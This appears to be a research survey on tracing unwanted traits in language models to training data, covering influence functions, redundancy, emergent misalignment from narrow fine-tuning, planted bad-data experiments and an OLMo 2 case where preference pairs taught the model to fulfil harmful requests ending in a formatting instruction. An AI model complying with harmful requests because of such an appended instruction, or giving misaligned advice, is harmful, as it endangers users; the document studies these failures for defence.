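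Koh and colleagues also showed why this correlation need not hold in general. Using the curvature that remains after the deletion removes much of the error. In the example with five numbers, deleting both tens leaves 0.6 of the curvature, and dividing the summed influence by that fraction gives the true change, 2.4/0.6 = 4. The correction is large when few of the remaining points resemble the deleted ones and small otherwise, so two groups with the same summed influence can have very different effects. On synthetic data built for the purpose, the summed influence and the corrected estimate had opposite signs. The researchers left open whether the good correlations they found would carry over to neural networks.

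Those experiments started from existing groups, but a developer has to find the group. Konrad and Kuschnig (2026), in *Finding Most Influential Sets*, give the example of a line fitted to five points. Deleting one point, A, changes the slope more than deleting any other. Yet the three points that change the slope most when deleted together do not include A. Each of the three has less effect than A while the other two remain, but deleting all three makes the line flat. A developer who starts with the highest single score picks A and never reaches the best set. Trying every set is impractical, since checking all groups of 10 among 100 points would take about 200 days at a millionth of a second each. Konrad and Kuschnig's algorithm finds the exact answer quickly, but only for effects that have a particular algebraic form, such as a regression coefficient.

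A partial remedy is to add a term for each pair of examples. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (Heo, Yun and colleagues, 2026) does this by including the curvature of the behaviour f, so that the estimate accounts for whether two examples push the model the same way. Its estimates tracked real retraining better than plain sums did on six combinations of small models and datasets. When used to choose instruction-tuning data for Llama-3.1-8B, the method also beat earlier influence and similarity methods on five of seven tasks. In that setting, picking the examples with the highest individual influence did worse than picking at random, which Heo and colleagues attribute to redundancy, because the top examples tended to be alike. The Llama experiment tested choosing data to add, however, and the method may not be equally good at finding data whose deletion removes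 a trait.

### Retraining is a different question

Influence functions are less reliable for neural networks than for logistic regression. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, split the gap between an influence estimate and a real retraining into five parts:

1. The estimate starts from the finished model, whereas retraining starts over and may settle somewhere else.
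2. Damping keeps the estimated weights close to the finished ones.
3. Most networks stop training before they reach a minimum, so part of what changes on retraining is the effect of training for longer.
4. The formula treats the model's response to a deletion as a straight line.
5. The calculation with the inverse Hessian is itself inexact.

The first three parts of the gap between influence estimates and retraining were the largest in every kind of model tested, including a small transformer language model. They arise because influence functions estimate the effect of a small adjustment to the finished model rather than the effect of retraining from the original starting point, not because of a mistake in the calculation. For five networks trained on images of handwritten digits, the correlation between influence estimates and the effect of retraining ranged from −0.55 to 0.45, while the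 correlation with the effect of the small adjustment ranged from 0.81 to 0.99. Each correlation was measured on 20 randomly chosen images, deleted one at a time. Most such deletions have tiny effects that are hard to measure, so the match with retraining may look worse than it would for the most influential images.

Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions are not fragile, contrary to *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020), which found frequent errors in deep and wide networks. Their defence is fair if the aim is to find mislabelled examples, but it is less useful for filtering training data, because the fourth part of the gap grew sharply as they removed more data. *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* (2023) adds that two training runs with slightly different losses drift apart, so the predictions hold only for a limited amount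 of further training.

Noise from the random seed makes the effect of a single example hard to measure. For a small network trained on a dataset about concrete, *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) reports a correlation of nearly 90 percent between the predicted and actual effects of single deletions, but only after averaging over hundreds of seeds. *LoRIF* (2026) needed 2,550 training runs to measure the effect of deleting each of 50 text sequences from a set of 1,024. Some methods also add noise to the scores by using random projections or random samples, and *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) describes averaging several independent sets of scores as common practice. The top 10 percent of examples, as scored on a single finished model, will therefore include some that mattered only in that run.

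### Many examples can teach the same trait

Suppose a fine-tuning set has 25,000 examples, 1,000 of which carry a trait, and the model acquires the trait whenever the data includes at least 200 of them. Deleting any one of the 1,000 leaves 999, so the exact influence of each is zero, the same as for the 24,000 unrelated examples, and ranking the examples by influence gives an arbitrary order. Even if the top 500 all happened to carry the trait, deleting them would leave another 500, and the retrained model would have the trait as strongly as before. The developer has to find at least 801. If an LLM judge catches 80 percent of the trait examples, 200 remain and the trait persists, but catching 81 percent removes it.

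No single example in this dataset is necessary for the trait, because the trait appears even without it. Any 200 of the trait examples are sufficient, because they produce the trait even when the others are missing. Philosophers call this overdetermination, and their usual illustration is a window struck by two stones at the same moment, either of which would have broken it.

Deleting one example and retraining tests whether that example is necessary for the trait, and influence functions approximate this test. Training on the selected examples alone tests whether they are sufficient. If a developer trains on only the top 500 and the trait appears, those examples are sufficient, but deleting them may not remove the trait because the remaining 500 may be sufficient too. Removing the trait requires deleting a group that is necessary as a whole, which here means at least 801 of the 1,000 examples.

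Real models probably don't have such a sharp threshold. Suppose instead that the trait appears in a share m/(m + 50) of answers, where m is the number of trait examples in the data. With all 1,000 examples, the rate is 95 percent. Each example now has a small positive influence, so a good method can rank the trait examples above the rest. But these influences add up to less than 5 percentage points, even though deleting all 1,000 examples would bring the rate to zero. Deleting 500 lowers the rate only to 91 percent, and deleting 800 lowers it to 80 percent. The repair is still possible despite the redundancy, but the filter has to remove almost all the trait examples before it has much effect, and a developer who tries it on 10 percent of the data may give up too early.

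Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned models on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, and about 45 percent of the models' answers were misaligned. Removing a random 20 percent of the examples barely changed that rate. Training on a random 5 percent, or about 295 examples, produced slightly more misalignment than the full set, although 1 percent was not enough. A random filter would have to delete more than nine tenths of this dataset to reduce the misalignment. However, the dataset contained only bad advice, and 295 such examples might have less effect if mixed with thousands of good ones. The choice of examples also mattered, since removing a selected 20 percent did change the rate.

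The remaining evidence for a trait may not look like the deleted examples. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies of grammar on this question. Misra and Mahowald removed phrases such as "a beautiful five days" from a training corpus, and the models could still handle the construction, apparently because they had learned it from related ones. Patil and colleagues reached a similar conclusion after filtering a range of grammatical phenomena out of 83 million words of Wikipedia. But Oba and colleagues inserted invented words into training text and found that models learned how to use them from direct examples and not from indirect ones. Sindlinger and colleagues ask whether the models in the filtering studies had really generalised, or had done modestly better than chance because of word combinations that the filters missed.

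Facts show a similar pattern. Ruis and colleagues used EK-FAC on models with 7 and 35 billion weights. The 500 most influential documents included one that supported the fact in only 30 to 55 percent of cases. In the other cases, either the method missed the relevant documents or the model had learned the fact from many sources, and we can't tell which from this figure alone.

### One source matters less in a larger dataset

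Redundancy should increase with dataset size, since a larger dataset is more likely to contain a substitute for any given example. Zheng Dai and David Gifford of MIT tested this on diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, and published the result in Nature Communications in August 2026. Retraining without each image in turn would take too much computation to be practical, as MIT's *When AI art has no author* explains, so they built a model in which deleting an image takes little computation.

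The researchers' model is an ensemble whose components train on different but overlapping parts of the data, according to the technology news site Diario TI. To delete an image, the researchers drop every component that trained on it, then generate the picture again from the same prompt and initial noise. They built 24 ensembles on seven public collections of 256 to 162,770 images, and deleted either one image, all photographs of one person or all works by one artist. They compared the pictures by pixels and content.

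Dai and Gifford found that deletions had less effect as the training set grew, which they call attribution decay. They saw the same thing on a smaller scale in models they retrained from scratch. An example reproduced in Semafor's *Gen AI outputs are unattributable, study finds* (2026) shows a picture from a model trained on the works of 744 artists, next to the versions it would have generated without each artist in turn. The researchers also tested crediting a picture to the training image it most resembles. The estimated share of false credits rose with the size of the dataset, so resemblance became a worse guide to causes as single causes became harder to find.

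The decay is an average tendency, and Dai and Gifford accept that even a large model can memorise particular images. *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning* (2023) reports a comparable result for a small classifier of handwritten digits. When the classifier was trained on all 60,000 images, the researchers could not distinguish the effect of deleting one image from training noise. The average p-value was 0.76, whereas a value below 0.05 usually counts as a detectable effect.

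Diario TI cautions that the results on images do not automatically apply to large language models. There is some reason to expect a similar decay in the influence of single documents, since Grosse and colleagues found that influence in language models was spread over many passages. But a developer repairing a trait deletes a share of the data, rather than one source as in Dai and Gifford's test. If 4 percent of the examples carry a trait, a larger dataset contains proportionally more of them, and deleting them all still removes 4 percent of the training signal. Decay is a problem mainly for a developer who can inspect only a fixed number of examples, say the top 1,000, whatever the size of the dataset. It also makes it harder to attribute a trait to one document or one annotator.

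### A broad trait can be easier to learn than a narrow one

Even a filter that finds every example of a broad trait can fail if the model learns the trait from narrower examples. Consider a model with two weights. The weight g makes its answers careless on every topic, and c makes them careless only on medical questions. Suppose pre-training has already given the model a strong representation of careless people, so one unit of g has three times the effect of one unit of c. The carelessness of an answer is then 3g + c on medical questions and 3g on all others.

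Training on careless medical answers continues until 3g + c = 1. The narrow solution, with c = 1 and g = 0, fits these data perfectly, but training doesn't reach it. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its effect, so starting from zero it increases g three times as fast as c and stops at g = 0.3 and c = 0.1. This agrees with a general result, cited by Bae and colleagues, that gradient descent on a quadratic loss ends at the solution closest to its starting point. The model's carelessness on other topics is 0.9, although the training data contained no careless answers on those topics.

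Deleting half of the medical examples changes nothing here, because the other half lead to the same solution. Adding careful answers on other topics works much better, since it requires 3g = 0, and then only c = 1 fits the data. This argument assumes that g is the stronger weight. If c had three times the effect of g, carelessness on other topics would be only 0.1.

Soligo and colleagues (2026) make this claim about real models in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*. As Paulo and colleagues describe the work, adding a KL divergence term to the training loss can produce narrow misalignment without the general kind. KL divergence measures how far one set of output probabilities is from another, so the term penalises the model for drifting from its original behaviour, much as the careful answers do in the model with two weights. The narrow solution therefore exists,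 but ordinary fine-tuning tends not to reach it. Reaching it cleanly may still be hard, since Kaczér and colleagues, also cited by Paulo and colleagues, tried several such constraints and none prevented emergent misalignment while fully preserving the narrow behaviour.

Zhang and colleagues repeated one narrow fine-tuning with different learning schedules to look for the narrow solution without adding a penalty. No strong run had better broad alignment at a similar or lower training loss. They could also use the model's activations on particular test questions before the narrow fine-tuning to predict how misaligned its answers to those questions would become. This fits the idea that earlier training determines where the effects of narrow fine-tuning spread.

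The evidence is mixed. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that misalignment from narrow fine-tuning was sensitive to minor properties of the data. A few aligned examples seemed to realign the models almost at once, but this was largely because the answers differed in length. After evening out the lengths, the researchers could repeatedly make the models misaligned and then aligned again. A preference for broad solutions that depends on answer length is not a very firm basis for predictions. Why narrow data have such broad effects "remains contested", according to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), partly because researchers have developed the rival explanations on different models and training setups.

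### What a filtering experiment should show

If the scores fail because the effects of individual examples don't add up, deleting the top-ranked examples should barely change the trait, while deleting all the planted examples should remove it. Choosing the examples to delete as a group should then help, as should averaging the scores over several seeds. The top of the ranking should also change noticeably between training runs.

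If the trait examples are redundant, the trait should barely change as the filter deletes more of them, then fall steeply near the end. Before that drop, a good filter should do hardly better than random removal. Training on a small random sample of the trait examples should also be enough to bring the trait back. An experiment that deletes only one fixed share of the data can't detect this pattern, because the trait could be unchanged after deleting 10 percent and gone after deleting 95 percent.

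Attribution decay predicts that deleting the same 500 examples, or the same author's examples, has less effect in a dataset of 1 million examples than in one of 10,000. Deleting the same percentage should have a similar effect in both. To test this, researchers would have to apply the same filter to datasets of several sizes.

If the broad solution is easier to learn, the trait should survive the removal of every example that visibly shows it, as long as the remaining data still favour the same persona. The trait could also survive if text written by a teacher model carries it in a form that no reader can see. Training only on examples that seem unrelated to the trait should then still produce it. Rosser and Lee tested OLMo 3 this way. Adding examples of the opposite behaviour on other topics should work better than deleting more data.

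## Experiments with deliberately planted bad data

In a planted-data experiment, researchers add training examples that they know will give a model a trait, then test whether an attribution method can find those examples and remove the trait. For comparison, they can retrain with only the planted examples removed. This run, which Rosser and Lee call the oracle, shows the best result a filter could achieve.

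Most experiments mix harmful examples with harmless ones so that researchers can count how many of the harmful ones a method finds. Others use only harmful examples, to test whether a method can identify which ones do the most damage.

### Risky financial advice mixed with ordinary conversations

Before using their methods on ordinary training data, Rosser and Lee tested them on a mixture of 6,000 examples of risky financial advice and 6,000 harmless conversations from UltraChat, a public dataset. Turner and colleagues had published the financial advice in 2025 for research on emergent misalignment. Training on the mixture makes a model misaligned, but training on the harmless half alone does not, so a filter could in principle remove the trait completely. To measure misalignment, Rosser and Lee asked each model eight general questions 100 times each and had GPT-4o judge the answers.

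Each method chose 6,000 of the 12,000 examples to delete. A perfect method would delete all the financial advice and none of the conversations.

| How the 6,000 examples were chosen | Harmful examples deleted | Harmful examples left | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deletion | 0 | 6,000 | 18.72% |
| Random | 3,019 | 2,981 | 13.94% |
| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 1,751 | 12.15% |
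| Activation shift | 4,058 | 1,942 | 6.14% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 1,417 | 2.65% |
| LLM judge | 5,837 | 163 | 0.00% |
| Known labels (oracle) | 6,000 | 0 | 0.00% |

The activation method scores each training example by how fine-tuning changed the model's activations on it. The score is high if that change points in the same direction as the change on prompts that bring out the trait.

The LLM judge missed only 163 harmful examples, less than 3 percent of the remaining data, and the retrained model gave no misaligned answers. The probe left 1,417 harmful examples, or 24 percent of the remaining data, but filtering with it still cut the rate of misaligned answers to 2.65 percent. Harmful examples seem to have much less effect when harmless ones outnumber them. By contrast, Paulo and colleagues got the full effect from about 295 pieces of bad career advice with no other data mixed in. A filter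 that misses some of the harmful data can therefore still work if plenty of good data remain.

EK-FAC did little better than random deletion. With about 800 answers per model, random sampling can shift each rate by around two percentage points either way, so the gap between 12.15 and 13.94 percent may be noise.

The test was also easy in that all the harmful examples gave financial advice, while the conversations covered many subjects. A method could have done well by picking out financial topics without recognising harm. Good and bad answers to the same kind of question are harder to separate.

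### Ranking examples that are all harmful

Paulo and colleagues wanted to know whether some harmful examples matter more than others. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B separately on 5,900 examples from each of three datasets of wrong or unsafe advice, on cars, careers and education. Before this fine-tuning, their judge rated more than 95 percent of the model's answers as aligned. After training on the career advice, about 45 percent of the answers were misaligned, meaning they scored below 3 on a scale from 0 to 9.

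They then deleted 20 percent of the examples (1,180) and retrained 12 times for each way of choosing them. Random deletion barely changed the rate, but deleting the most influential examples lowered it to about 40 percent, and deleting the least influential ones raised it to almost 55 percent. The results hardly changed when they repeated some of the remaining examples to keep the number of training steps the same, so shorter training doesn't explain the differences.

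A model that gives misaligned answers 40 percent of the time is clearly not repaired, but no 20 percent filter is likely to repair a model trained only on bad advice, because the examples are so redundant. The gap of almost 15 points between the two filtered models is more informative. Both trained on 4,720 pieces of bad advice, so the scores must contain information about how much harm each example does.

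Deleting bad advice can therefore make a model more misaligned. Training on only the least influential examples still produces a misaligned model, but their effect is weaker. When Paulo and colleagues trained on different 5 percent subsets of the data, the misalignment rate ranged from 20 to 60 percent. The effect of the full dataset seems to be somewhat like an average over its examples, so deleting the mild ones makes it stronger.

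These results could also come from a dataset with a few very harmful examples, a few mild ones and a large uniform middle. To check, the researchers trained a separate model on each tenth of the ranked data. The misalignment rate generally fell from the most influential tenth to the least, though not at every step. The top tenth produced about 20 points more misalignment than a random tenth, and the bottom tenth about 20 points less. When the researchers repeated examples to keep the number of training steps constant, the top 1 percent (59 examples) produced most of the full effect, while the bottom 1 percent produced very little.

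The scores came from answers to the same 44 questions used to measure the result, which is a possible flaw. Scoring with only half of the questions gave the same pattern on the full set, so the method was not simply fitted to the test questions.

The reason some examples matter more is less clear. Many of the most influential ones are absurd. One tells a digital strategist to avoid all courses and post randomly on social media, and another suggests explaining a career break by claiming to have worked undercover for an intelligence agency. In one example near the bottom of the ranking, an analyst with nine years of experience asks for a rigorous course in risk analysis, and the assistant recommends beginner's Excel. The difference isn't consistent, though, because one of the ten least influential examples also tells the user not to bother with formal education.

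Paulo and colleagues had an LLM judge rate each example for wrongness, potential for harm, vulnerability of the user, subtlety and confidence. Influence correlated moderately with wrongness and overconfidence. But selecting training data by these ratings changed the misalignment rate less than selecting by influence did, and the researchers say they have no convincing explanation for this. An example's length and training loss predicted almost nothing.

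### Finding harmful examples and ranking them by effect

For the career advice data, harmfulness scores were much worse than influence scores at identifying which examples affected misalignment. Deleting the 20 percent that the WildGuard classifier scored as most harmful did not significantly change the misalignment rate, and deleting the 20 percent it scored as least harmful raised the rate only to about 47 percent.

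A filter that finds more of the harmful examples can still remove less of the trait. Suppose a dataset contains 800 weak examples that contribute one unit each to the trait and 200 strong examples that contribute ten units each, and the effects add up to 2,800 units. One filter finds all the weak examples and half the strong ones, 900 in total, which leaves 1,000 units. Another finds all the strong examples but only 300 weak ones, 500 in total, which leaves 500 units.

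Paulo and colleagues saw a milder version of this when they mixed good and bad advice in equal parts. WildGuard correctly sorted every example in the top and bottom 20 percent of its ranking, and EK-FAC correctly sorted 96 percent. Training only on the 20 percent that either method rated safest produced no misalignment. But when they deleted the 20 percent rated worst and trained on the rest, the models filtered with EK-FAC were slightly less misaligned than those filtered with WildGuard, even though more bad advice remained in their data.

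On the financial-advice mixture, EK-FAC removed 191 more harmful examples than the activation method did, but the model retrained after EK-FAC's filtering gave about twice as many misaligned answers. EK-FAC was therefore poor at ranking examples by effect in this study, though it was good at it in the other.

The difference may come from how each team described the behaviour to the method. Paulo and colleagues contrasted misaligned with aligned answers to the same question, whereas Rosser and Lee computed influence on a set of target queries and describe no such contrast. Paulo and colleagues' result shows a smaller effect but is better supported, because they trained 12 models for each filter, while Rosser and Lee give one rate per method and don't report how much it varies between training runs.

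Ranking suspect examples by effect is useful when there are too many to delete, or when they also teach something the developer wants to keep. If a judge finds nearly all the harmful examples and the remaining data are good, the developer doesn't need to rank the harmful ones.

### Scores from one model work less well for another

Paulo and colleagues repeated the filtering on seven Qwen models and three Llama models, with 1 to 14 billion weights. All ten models became misaligned after training on the same advice. Deleting the most influential fifth of the examples left every model less misaligned than deleting the least influential fifth did. For most models, this difference was larger than with WildGuard.

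However, the models did not agree closely on which examples were influential. Scores from two training runs of the same model had a rank correlation of 0.75 to 0.85. Between different models, the correlation was mostly 0.3 to 0.6 on the car advice and sometimes negative on the other two datasets.

The researchers then filtered OLMo's training data with scores from Qwen and Llama models. This usually changed misalignment in the intended direction, but OLMo's own scores worked better. Results were similar when they retrained Qwen 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B on data filtered with other models' scores. Scores from a model in the same family were not clearly better than scores from a model in another family.

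A developer who uses one model's influence scores to clean a dataset therefore can't expect the same benefit when training the next model on it. Scoring the data with a small model to save compute would probably also lose part of the effect.

### Harmful data that do not resemble the trait

*Concept Influence*, written mostly by researchers at FAR.AI, an AI safety organisation, also tests cases where the harm is harder to see than in risky financial advice. Its four mixtures consist of political opinions, medical advice, computer code and school arithmetic, and half the answers in each are misaligned. The misaligned arithmetic answers contain mistakes but nothing malicious. In one, a girl sells 48 hair clips in April and half as many in May, and the answer gives a total of 144 instead of 72.

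The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on each mixture and had a judge score the models from 0 to 100 for two traits, evil and sycophancy. Deleting the highest-scoring examples and retraining substantially reduced the trait in every setting. For the evil trait in Qwen, Concept Influence, which estimates each example's influence on a persona direction, gave the best results on all four mixtures.

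The two faster scores, vector filter and projection difference, did better than standard influence functions on the opinions and medical advice, where the training text resembles the trait. They did worse on the arithmetic, where the vector filter sometimes failed to find the harmful examples at all.

The ranking of the methods changed with the trait. For sycophancy, projection difference did best on the opinions and medical advice. The researchers suspect this is because Qwen was already somewhat sycophantic, at about 5 percent, and projection difference corrects for traits a model already has. In its abstract, *Concept Influence* describes the new methods only as comparable to standard influence functions, which is more cautious than its account of these experiments.

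Fine-tuning Qwen on the full insecure-code mixture gave it an evil score near 1 percent, so an audit of that model would have found almost nothing. Training on only the most influential examples from the same mixture gave a score about ten times as high. The harmless half had apparently masked the effect of the other half. A developer who reuses part of such a dataset for another model could therefore get a trait that the first model hardly showed. The effect also depends on the model, since the same mixture did not make Llama misaligned at all.

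The researchers also tried deleting groups of examples instead of single ones, which is one way to deal with examples that can replace one another. They defined the groups using the features of a sparse autoencoder. Groups chosen with Concept Influence worked better than groups chosen with standard influence functions, especially when they deleted between 25 and 80 percent of the data. When they deleted more than about half of the data, the Concept Influence groups also contained more of the planted examples.

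### Removing 30 examples from about 10,000

In the safety test of the DATE-LM benchmark, Jiao and colleagues planted far fewer bad examples. They added 97, 66 or 70 unsafe examples, drawn from three public safety datasets, to 10,000 harmless conversations and fine-tuned three models with 1 to 8 billion weights. For each method, they then deleted the 30 examples it ranked most unsafe and retrained. GPT-4o scored the new models' answers to unsafe requests from 1 to 5. The figures below are the percentage of Llama 3.1 8B's answers that got the worst score.

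| Training data | ToxicChat | XSTest-response | JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless and unsafe examples | 40.7 | 86.0 | 60.0 |
| Harmless examples only | 32.0 | 62.0 | 56.0 |
| 30 removed with LESS | 22.7 | 72.0 | 55.3 |
| 30 removed with WildGuard | 27.3 | 86.0 | 58.7 |
| 30 removed with GradSafe | 30.7 | 80.0 | 70.0 |
| 30 removed by similarity of internal states | 29.3 | 80.0 | 74.0 |

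GradSafe compares gradients as LESS does, but without adjusting for the optimiser. LESS gave the lowest rate of unsafe answers in all nine combinations of model and dataset, which would be unlikely if the four methods were equally good. But WildGuard was better on average at detecting the unsafe examples, so here too, better detection of harmful data did not mean a larger reduction in harmful behaviour.

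The individual numbers are unreliable. On ToxicChat, all four filtered models were safer than the model trained only on harmless conversations, even though at least 67 of the 97 unsafe examples remained in their data. On JailbreakBench, two of the filters left the model less safe than no filter at all. The researchers averaged over five rounds of generating answers, which doesn't account for differences between training runs. They also didn't test deleting 30 examples at random for comparison, so the experiment can show that LESS beat the other methods but not how much of the improvement came from its choice of examples.

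In another test, Jiao and colleagues planted false facts. For 20 entities, they changed half of the training answers, for example to say that an Italian cheese came from Canada. They then ranked the training examples with different methods, deleted the 10 highest-ranked per entity, and retrained. They tested the retrained models on questions to which the original model had given the planted answer five times out of five. Llama 3.1 8B still gave the planted answer in 1 percent of cases when they had ranked the examples by gradient similarity, 23 percent with LESS, and 27 percent with a word-overlap search.

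Part of the steep fall from 100 percent would probably have happened without any deletions. The researchers had selected questions that the first model got wrong every time, and a new training run would change some of those answers anyway. Half of the training examples for each entity also gave the true answer. Before any deletion, Llama 3.1 8B gave the false answer 44 percent of the time and the true one 37 percent of the time on the wider set of test questions. Because these rates were so close, removing a few examples may have been enough to change the answer. A broad trait with many supporting examples is unlikely to be so finely balanced.

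### Deleting influential examples and rewriting them

In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of treating the same influential examples: deleting them, counting them twice, and replacing their answers while keeping the prompts. They used ordinary SFT data with nothing planted in it. The target behaviour was abstention, meaning declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer, such as how long it will be before AI takes over the world.

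The researchers used EK-FAC to rank the training data by its influence on 300 refusals to guess, and took 2.5 percent of the data from each end of the ranking. One example that favoured abstention explained that the assistant can't give a social security number for Alice from Wonderland because she is fictional. In one that worked against abstention, the user asked whether the assistant knew two pieces of music, and the assistant confidently compared them. The researchers then retrained four models with 1 to 7 billion weights, keeping the order of the data fixed, and compared each treatment of the selected data with the same treatment of randomly chosen examples.

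Deleting or double-counting the selected examples had weak effects that varied between models and sometimes went in the wrong direction. Other weights showed no steady relationship between the weight and the behaviour. Luo and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which deleting or reweighting influence-selected examples often worked little better than doing the same to random ones.

Rewriting the selected answers worked much better. Models abstained more often after the researchers replaced these answers with refusals to guess, and less often after they replaced them with direct answers. Both effects were larger and lasted longer during training than those from rewriting random examples. The researchers drew the refusals from a varied pool so that the models wouldn't just learn one stock phrase. They found the same general pattern for refusals of unsafe requests.

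Deletion's failure is not surprising, because the remaining 97.5 percent of the data could teach the same behaviour. Rewriting both removes the original examples and adds new ones, which makes it a promising repair but weaker evidence about the cause. The rewritten 2.5 percent could teach a model to abstain whether or not the original versions had made it overconfident. The comparison with random rewriting does show that the influence scores picked out prompts where a new answer has an unusually large effect.

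### What planted data cannot show

Researchers who plant a trait usually choose one that filtering the data can remove. Rosser and Lee selected their mixture partly because its harmless half did not cause misalignment. When an audit finds a trait in an ordinary model, nobody knows in advance whether deleting any part of the data would remove it. Without labels, researchers also can't do an oracle run, which retrains the model without exactly the bad examples. Success on planted data shows that a method can find a concentrated cause when there is one. The same methods barely changed most of the habits that Rosser and Lee later studied in OLMo 3's ordinary training data.

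Researchers who plant the bad data also know how much to delete. In the financial-advice test, every method removed 6,000 examples because 6,000 were harmful. If the limit had been 3,000, even a perfect judge would have left 3,000 harmful examples in the data. A developer with ordinary data has to guess the number, and if the guess is too low, the scoring method can wrongly appear to have failed.

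The choice of harmful examples can also make the search easier. Jiao and colleagues scored the training data by comparing it with other examples from the same unsafe dataset. When they used unsafe answers from the trained model instead, detection mostly failed. On JailbreakBench with a model of 1 billion weights, the score for LESS fell from 1.000 (a perfect ranking) to 0.002 (no better than a random order). This is a serious problem because an auditor would normally start from the model's own bad answers. But Paulo and colleagues did get useful rankings from a model's own answers by contrasting the misaligned ones with the aligned ones.

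Planted traits also tend to be ones that people can easily recognise and label. *Concept Influence* also studies a trait that was not planted, using OpenAssistant, a collection of real conversations written by volunteers, about 2 to 3 percent of it toxic. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on all the English conversations raised its score on an instruction-following test from 38 to 67 and its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5 percent that the vector filter ranked safest gave the same instruction-following score and an evil score of 0.8.

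The researchers also found that the evil score generally rose with the amount of training data, so some of the improvement may come from training on less data. Nobody planted the toxic conversations, but a reader can recognise many of them as toxic. A habit such as presenting both sides of every question doesn't make any single conversation look wrong, so researchers would have no obvious examples to plant or count.

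## Harmful compliance traced to preference data in OLMo 2

The DPO stage of OLMo 2 taught the model to fulfil some harmful requests when they ended in a harmless formatting instruction. Xiao and Aranguri traced this to specific preference pairs, and repeating the DPO stage without those pairs removed most of the behaviour. This is the clearest success in tracing and removing an unwanted trait when nobody had deliberately poisoned the data.

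OLMo 2 7B complied in about 7 percent of cases on average, but the rate varied widely between prompts, and on one prompt it complied in 95 of 100 answers. The larger OLMo 2 32B complied in 25 percent of cases. The added instruction needn't have anything to do with the harmful part of the request. Users often add such instructions, but standard safety tests send the harmful request alone, which the model nearly always refused, so a developer relying on those tests would have missed the problem.

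### Finding the behaviour and the pairs behind it

Xiao and Aranguri wanted a way to find such changes without knowing in advance what to look for. For a test prompt p, they took the model's answers from before and after DPO, fed both to the earlier model, and subtracted one set of average activations from the other. For a preference pair with prompt q, they did the same with the accepted and rejected answers. The score is the cosine similarity of the two differences:

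score = cos[a(p, new answer) − a(p, old answer), a(q, accepted) − a(q, rejected)].

A score near 1 means that training on the pair pushes the model in the direction its answer changed, and a negative score means that training pushes it the other way.

They computed these scores for random samples of real user prompts and preference pairs, then sorted the grid to put similar rows and similar columns next to each other. They used blocks of high scores to choose which habits to check by hand. One block concerned bold type, which the model used about six times as often after DPO, and another concerned longer replies to short greetings. A third contained harmful requests that the model refused before DPO but fulfilled afterward, along with preference pairs that rewarded compliance.

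The clustering may have contributed less to the discovery than the paper suggests. In their shorter published summary, Xiao and Aranguri say they first noticed the behaviour in a set of real user prompts with an unusual format. They don't claim that clustering alone would have found it again, because the block mixes requests that include a formatting instruction with harmful requests in general.

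To rank all the pairs, the researchers built a probe for this one behaviour. They had another model, Grok 4, write 8,000 harmful requests and kept the 150 that got a harmful answer only from the model after DPO and only with the formatting instruction. The probe is the average of the 150 activation differences. Adding it to the pre-DPO model's activations raised compliance from 0 to 29 percent on requests with a formatting instruction and barely changed it on the others, so the probe represents this behaviour rather than harmfulness in general.

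The highest-ranked pairs mostly contained requests for crude or sexually explicit comic fiction or for mockery of a public figure, often with detailed instructions on style. In each pair, the accepted answer complied and the rejected answer refused. Ai2 had collected answers from 20 language models, had GPT-4o grade them, and accepted the one with the highest grade. A pair therefore trained the model to comply whenever GPT-4o preferred a harmful answer to a refusal.

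The lowest-ranked pairs covered much the same material, but their accepted answers were refusals, so the dataset trained the model both to comply with and to refuse similar requests. Xiao and Aranguri describe the top-ranked pairs as mislabelled. That is fair for some, but whether others are mislabelled depends on the developer's policy. In one of the lowest-ranked pairs, the accepted answer refused to write a sarcastic critique of a children's television show, and few developers would want that refusal.

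### Results of deleting and swapping pairs

Xiao and Aranguri repeated the DPO stage after deleting the top-ranked pairs, or after swapping their accepted and rejected answers. They compared the probe with LESS, a gradient-based method, and with an LLM judge that scored how much more toxic the accepted answer was than the rejected one. They measured the percentage of harmful answers to requests with a formatting instruction, which was 7.63 percent at baseline.

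| Ranking | 3,000 deleted | 12,000 deleted | 30,000 deleted | 3,000 swapped | 12,000 swapped | 30,000 swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 6.78 | 8.18 | 6.67 | 7.68 | 5.16 | 4.96 |
| Gradients (LESS) | 3.75 | 3.10 | 5.78 | 6.71 | 2.57 | 2.51 |
| Probe | 5.13 | 3.30 | 2.86 | 6.38 | 6.33 | 1.66 |
| LLM judge | 3.48 | 3.90 | 3.61 | 6.89 | 4.63 | 3.73 |

The best filter deleted 30,000 of the 378,341 pairs, about 8 percent, and cut the behaviour by 63 percent. The LLM judge halved it by deleting 3,000 pairs, less than 1 percent. Deletions that small had little effect on the models that Paulo and colleagues trained only on bad advice. The difference is probably that OLMo 2's remaining data still contained many pairs that rewarded refusal, so deleting some of the pairs that rewarded harmful compliance was enough to shift the balance toward refusal.

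Filtering did not measurably harm the model's abilities. The model trained without 30,000 pairs, chosen by probe score, solved 72.9 percent of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 72.5 percent for the baseline, and its score for following instructions was also unchanged. It refused 9.2 percent of safe requests, compared with 6.8 percent for the baseline, a difference only slightly larger than the sampling error. Skipping DPO would also avoid the behaviour, but the model before DPO solved only 53.8 percent of the mathematics problems.

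Swapping the labels of the top 30,000 pairs cut the rate of harmful answers by 78 percent, to 1.66 percent. Swapping 30,000 random pairs also lowered the rate, to 4.96 percent, so part of the drop did not depend on the probe's choice of pairs. A random swap usually reverses a good preference, which weakens everything DPO teaches, including compliance. Compared with changing the same number of random pairs, using the probe to choose them lowered the rate by 3.3 percentage points under swapping and 3.8 under deletion. Swapping therefore reached a lower rate than deletion without making better use of the probe's ranking. It also lowered the mathematics score by about 4 points, whichever method chose the pairs, and refusals of safe requests rose to 11.2 percent when the probe chose them.

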